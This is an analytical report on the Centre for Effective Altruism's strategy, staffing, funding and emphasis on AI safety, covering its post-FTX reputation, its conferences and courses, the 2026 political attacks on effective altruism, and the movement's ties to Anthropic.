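CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66 during 2025, as it hired 38 people and lost 14. Thirteen of the 38 were transfers, nine from EV's operations staff and four from EA Funds, so more than half of the net increase came from people who already worked under the same umbrella organisation. The operations team grew from 5 to 16 because CEA was taking over work that EV had done for it. Zach and Oscar say CEA approved of most of the departures, either because of poor performance or because people's roles no longer suited its strategy.

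Robinson's plan for 2025 and 2026 is based on what he calls "stewardship". Before he arrived, CEA had mostly provided services such as conferences and the Forum. Under the plan, it would also take on problems that affected the whole movement and were no one's particular responsibility. He said this did not make CEA the movement's owner. The board had been open to other directions when it hired him, but CEA says in its strategy that it chose not to wind down, break up, change its name or become an AI organisation.

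The strategy aims to grow the community, improve its reputation, find it more sources of funding, and strengthen CEA itself. Robinson wrote that the movement had been in "a defensive crouch" for more than two years. CEA deliberately put off trying to grow in 2024, then tried in 2025 and beat its targets.

The work on reputation has gone more slowly. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, hoped to have seven by December, and ended the year with three. Some candidates were nervous about the damage to the movement's reputation. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people who knew of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year earlier. CEA doesn't claim credit for this. By late 2026 much of the hostility was about AI. eNCA reported that a White House memo had accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", and that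 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had linked it to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Robinson saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement's ideas.

The third aim is also partly a response to FTX. While Bankman-Fried was giving, many people in the movement came to think that money was almost unlimited and ordinary donations hardly mattered. His bankruptcy left the movement relying even more on Open Philanthropy. Robinson calls such a concentration of funding a huge risk, but admits CEA has little experience of raising money from a wide range of donors. Its main steps in 2025 were to absorb EA Funds and recruit a director for it.

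CEA has had a serious failure of its own since FTX. In autumn 2024 an employee gave its human resources staff a document of complaints about a colleague, which included inappropriate material about a sexual assault the colleague had suffered. Several staff handled the document without recognising the problem, and CEA investigated only after the colleague went to its legal team in August 2025. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologised publicly, said he was among those at fault and said that CEA had been too focused on following a standard procedure. He gave a fuller public account than EV had given of FTX, although he said the law limited what he could disclose.

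In September 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) made public that Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, had hired Ellison, who ran Alameda and went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud. She had already worked there for two months under the name Carol. Austin Chen of Manifund argued that she had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors and served her sentence, and deserved a chance to contribute. Robinson agreed that people can change but thought she had not yet earned a role with influence over charitable money. He wrote that the movement had once "extended trust too easily and too fast", and that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. CEA has no power over whom another organisation hires, so withholding access to its own programmes is one of the few sanctions it can use.

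## How CEA steers people toward AI safety

CEA's stated policy is to promote the principles of effective altruism instead of any one cause. In practice, its programmes give the most attention to AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Robinson acknowledged this in a 2024 post about his plans as the new chief executive and said he expected it to continue.

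He calls the policy "principles-first". His four principles are to care about how many lives a problem affects, to look for the truth instead of defending one's own views, to help those who need it most however distant they are, and to accept trade-offs because time and money are limited. None of these is specific to AI, but they can still lead people to AI safety, because an AI disaster that killed everyone would be about as large as a problem can get. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and this view makes preventing extinction even more important.

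### Courses, conferences and grants

CEA began working on AI safety in its early years, when it partnered on the Global Priorities Project with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre of research on risks from AI. The project wrote mainly for policymakers, so it did little to recruit newcomers.

The introductory course reaches far more people. As of 2024, its first three weeks used global health to show how much charities differ in their impact, and animal welfare to encourage concern for others unlike oneself. The next three covered longtermism, risks from AI and the "most important century" thesis, which holds that AI could make this century the most consequential in history. The last weeks covered thinking for oneself, less common causes and putting the ideas into practice. Starting with familiar examples is sensible teaching, but the order may also make AI look like the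 argument's conclusion.

About 43% of the content on the three main stages at the 2023 EA Global conferences was about reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global health and development made up 14%, animal welfare 10%, and content about no particular cause 33%. AI's share was smaller than 43%, because existential risk also includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Meetups and workshops away from the main stages were less focused on particular causes.

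CEA went further in 2024 by devoting its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. The reasons Robinson gives include the priorities of CEA's funder, curiosity about single-cause events, and the interests of people who usually attend in the Bay Area. The 2025 conference there had no such theme. In London that year, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse spoke in the closing session about the movement's relationship to AI safety. *A reflection on EA Global London 2025* describes a room of more than 400 people, some standing.

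The conferences also put people in touch with employers. According to *10 years of EA Global* (2025), CEA had held 24 of them for more than 18,000 attendees. Some of the contacts lead to AI work. For example, Bentham's Bulldog found a job through a conference contact at Forethought, which now studies the transition to a world with advanced AI.

CEA has run or supported several invitation-only meetings for people already in senior roles. In 2016 it began holding an EA Leaders Forum, where they discussed strategy, and it was still running a successor, the Meta Coordination Forum, when Robinson wrote. Its events team has also supported two Summits on Existential Security and one summit on effective giving.

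The Long-Term Future Fund supports AI safety more directly, by paying for work in the field. CEA can't take credit for all of the fund's grants, because for years the fund's managers did not answer to CEA.

### Why AI comes first

Robinson says the emphasis exists partly because CEA's staff tend to agree with it. In an informal survey in 2023, they chose reducing existential risk most often as a key priority, followed by AI. Robinson also says that CEA defers to people who have thought a lot about which causes matter most, since it has little expertise of its own in comparing them.

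The third reason is money. Most of CEA's funding came from one team at Open Philanthropy, whose job was to build up the field working on global catastrophic risks and which focused on emerging technologies. Robinson wrote that it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To get more funding, CEA also had to make progress on measures the team cared about. Robinson expected funders interested in other causes to be less willing to pay for community building.

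Funding is probably the most important of the three, because it constrains even a chief executive who wants a different balance. The reasons also overlap. Open Philanthropy funded many of the organisations whose leaders CEA consults, and CEA hires from the same community. Agreement among the three groups is therefore weaker evidence that AI deserves the most attention than if they had reached their views separately.

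Robinson concedes part of this. He worried that CEA could create an echo chamber by using a survey of Meta Coordination Forum attendees to justify more work on existential risk, then inviting more people who do that work to the next forum, where their answers would support the same conclusion. But he thought he could leave the matter open because staff views and funding also favored that work.

CEA could avoid the loop by following surveys of the whole community, but Robinson rejects this because some members have thought much less than others about which causes to choose, and because CEA exists to improve the world, not to satisfy members. He described the community as CEA's "team, not its customers", which annoyed several readers. One of them, who had helped to found EA Global and ran it for about two years, replied that much of CEA's power comes from being seen as the community's representative,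 so it owes the community a say. Another reader thought CEA owed the community less when it came to conferences, because anyone who disliked the programme could organise a rival event.

The second reader has a point, since nobody has to attend EA Global. But he also noted that money from Open Philanthropy, and formerly from FTX's foundation, had helped CEA run conferences that others couldn't match. A rival with different priorities would have to find other funders.

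### Speaking for the whole movement

CEA has sometimes presented its own priorities as the movement's. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists five cases among its mistakes:

- EA Global had no strong content on animal advocacy in 2015 and 2016. The organisers did not work in that field and did not seek enough advice from people who did.
- From late 2017 to early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, then the community's most popular cause.
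- The second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, published in 2018, gave far more space to AI than to any other cause. It claimed to represent the movement's thinking, but actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff.
- CEA kept the name "EA Leaders Forum" until 2019, although it had come to invite a disproportionate number of people from longtermist organisations and those working on catastrophic risks.
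- An advanced online course gave AI safety and biological risks more attention than global health or animals from early 2021 until 2022.

All five projects left out or played down global poverty, animals or the people who work on them, and four favoured longtermist causes. Carelessness alone would probably not have produced such a consistent pattern. CEA has since corrected each case. For example, it consulted critics of the *Handbook* before writing a new edition, and had a panel of experts advise on EA Global. It also concluded that it should have either made these projects representative or said clearly that they weren't. Robinson's post says clearly that CEA as a whole isn't representative.

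### How many people changed course

Most of the evidence that CEA moves people into AI safety comes from personal stories and from surveys that were not designed to measure CEA's effect. In one of the better stories, Robinson's own, a friend spent years trying and failing to interest him in AI safety. Robinson saw it as "a delusion of privileged tech bros" who had picked a risk that made their own work seem important. He changed his mind only after joining Open Philanthropy to work on other causes and spending many hours with people who shared his values but disagreed with him about AI. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at the New York conference in October 2026, also found the movement's interest in AI off-putting at first and now thinks he was "totally wrong", according to eNCA.

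Changes of mind like these are common. In the 2019 EA Survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed which cause they prioritised since joining the movement. Robinson infers that thousands of people have switched. Neither figure shows which causes people moved between or who prompted the change.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people who were working on longtermist problems, or seemed likely to, what had led them there. Their answers can help rank those influences, but can't show what the same people would have done without them. The survey also left out everyone who encountered the same ideas and went into something else.

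Training programmes report impressive numbers that have a similar weakness. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) began as a side project of people connected with a Stanford student initiative. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants, so it starts with talented people who already want to do this work. CEA doesn't run MATS either, though some MATS scholars may have come through CEA's groups and conferences.

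Separating CEA's share from that of 80,000 Hours is even harder. One person might read 80,000 Hours' career guide, join a university group that CEA supports, meet an employer at EA Global and then train at MATS, and all of them could reasonably count her as a success. CEA's own count of people in high-impact jobs covers every cause, so it doesn't measure how many people CEA brought into AI safety. CEA has probably brought a fair number of people into the field, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how many.

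### Principles or AI

Some people in the movement think CEA should specialise in AI. If AI is much more urgent than other problems, an organisation devoted to it could build more expertise and better relationships in the field. A broad movement also lets one group's troubles spread to the others, as happened when FTX collapsed. Robinson grants that a scandal in AI safety could hurt people who campaign for farmed animals.

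He answers that the causes benefit from contact with one another. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal-welfare campaigners how to approach regulation and how to win voluntary commitments from companies. A community built around general principles can also change its priorities as the world changes, and he thinks it would cope better with new problems, such as the possible sentience of digital minds, than one devoted only to making AI safe. And many people who ask how to do more good with their careers would never respond to an advertisement for AI safety.

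That last argument should appeal even to a funder who cares only about AI, since Robinson ignored the direct pitch and was persuaded through the broader movement. It also gives sceptics reason to see the general courses as a funnel for AI safety. Robinson wrote that he hopes CEA's work will help humanity navigate advanced AI, but that this isn't his only reason for promoting the principles.

80,000 Hours made the opposite choice in March 2025, announcing that it would concentrate on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. MacAskill proposed something in between in an essay that October. He thought the movement should prepare for AGI more broadly, rather than narrowing to AI safety or returning to its older causes. This work would include neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems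 and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

80,000 Hours' decision makes CEA's policy easier to defend. Robinson had argued that the movement needed both general and specialised organisations, and it now has one fewer general organisation. But the policy will matter less if the programmes keep drifting toward AI, and the 2023 conference figures are too old to show whether they have.

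### The attacks of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax, and members of his administration attacked effective altruism. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael traced the push for AI safety to a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

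About a week later, a memo that listed "shrimp over families" among its complaints began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House wrote it. The adviser accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and presented Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as one of the movement's builders. Amodei says he isn't a member.

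Much of the memo, such as its passages on veganism and abortion, has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The pipeline charge has more truth in it. Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 by funding researchers and training, and CEA's courses and conferences introduce people to the subject. But recruiting people to work on a risk doesn't show that the risk is imaginary. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) argued in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that the movement's early warnings had been borne out, and cited recent hacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

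The campaign may also have failed to meet its own goals. Forlini (2026) noted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them sometimes. He agreed that AI safety gets the most emphasis but said it would be false to equate the movement with it. He added that for many years global health and development had received much more money than AI.

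The figures for 2025 don't support him. Jacob Davis examined Coefficient Giving's spending in a public grants database for his Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Of roughly $840 million in 2025 grants, he found nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. The database seems to be incomplete, since Coefficient Giving says it directed more than $1 billion that year. But the funder's own *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a combined total for people and farmed animals of a little over $400 million, still less than half of what it directed.

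Besides Coefficient Giving, the movement includes the charity evaluator GiveWell, which made $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Some of that money came from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two funders' totals counts it twice. Even with the double counting, the total for global health is only about $570 million, which is not "much more" than the $490 million for long-term risks.

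Robinson's claim probably does hold for 2026 and for the movement's earlier history. Coefficient Giving spent only $46 million on technical AI safety in 2024, before raising that to $157 million in 2025. In July 2026 it increased its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, although its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge. The claim is also about donations across the movement, whereas CEA's own main funding came from the catastrophic-risk side.

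Davis also complains more broadly that AI safety funding mostly supports a small community's own conferences and fellowships. He argues that the field is no longer neglected because Anthropic went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion, but he confuses investment in building AI with spending on making it safe. He is more persuasive when he points out that much safety research has also made AI systems more capable, a worry many people in the movement share.

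### Ties to AI companies

The administration accuses the movement of holding the AI industry back, but other critics think the movement is too close to the industry to do so. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants humanists to take the lead instead. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made many effective altruists and sympathisers on its staff very rich.

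The effective altruism movement has close personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leading advocates, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, left in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving says some of the people it tries to hire think they could do as much good working on safety at an AI company, where they might earn millions of dollars a year.

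In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". That goes too far, since neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei identifies with the movement and the company's biggest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But employees with a fortune in company shares do face a conflict of interest, because they have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown in AI development, whatever brought them to the job. As a precaution, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would donate any shares from its charitable investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

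CEA's most direct tie to a leading AI company was through Robinson, who helped oversee Anthropic for almost two years while he was head of CEA. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when it began in 2023, while he was interim head of Effective Ventures' American charity. The trust chooses members of Anthropic's board and advises the company's leaders on benefits and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that his term had ended.

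Like Anthropic's other trustees, Robinson had no financial stake in the company. The role could be useful because it gave someone who takes AI risks seriously a say in who sat on the board. But it also gave him a responsibility to one of the companies that hire people from the movement, while he ran an organisation that is supposed to help those people think independently about where to work. When he left, he praised Anthropic's leaders for their commitment to safety and said he was grateful that the company remained in their hands.
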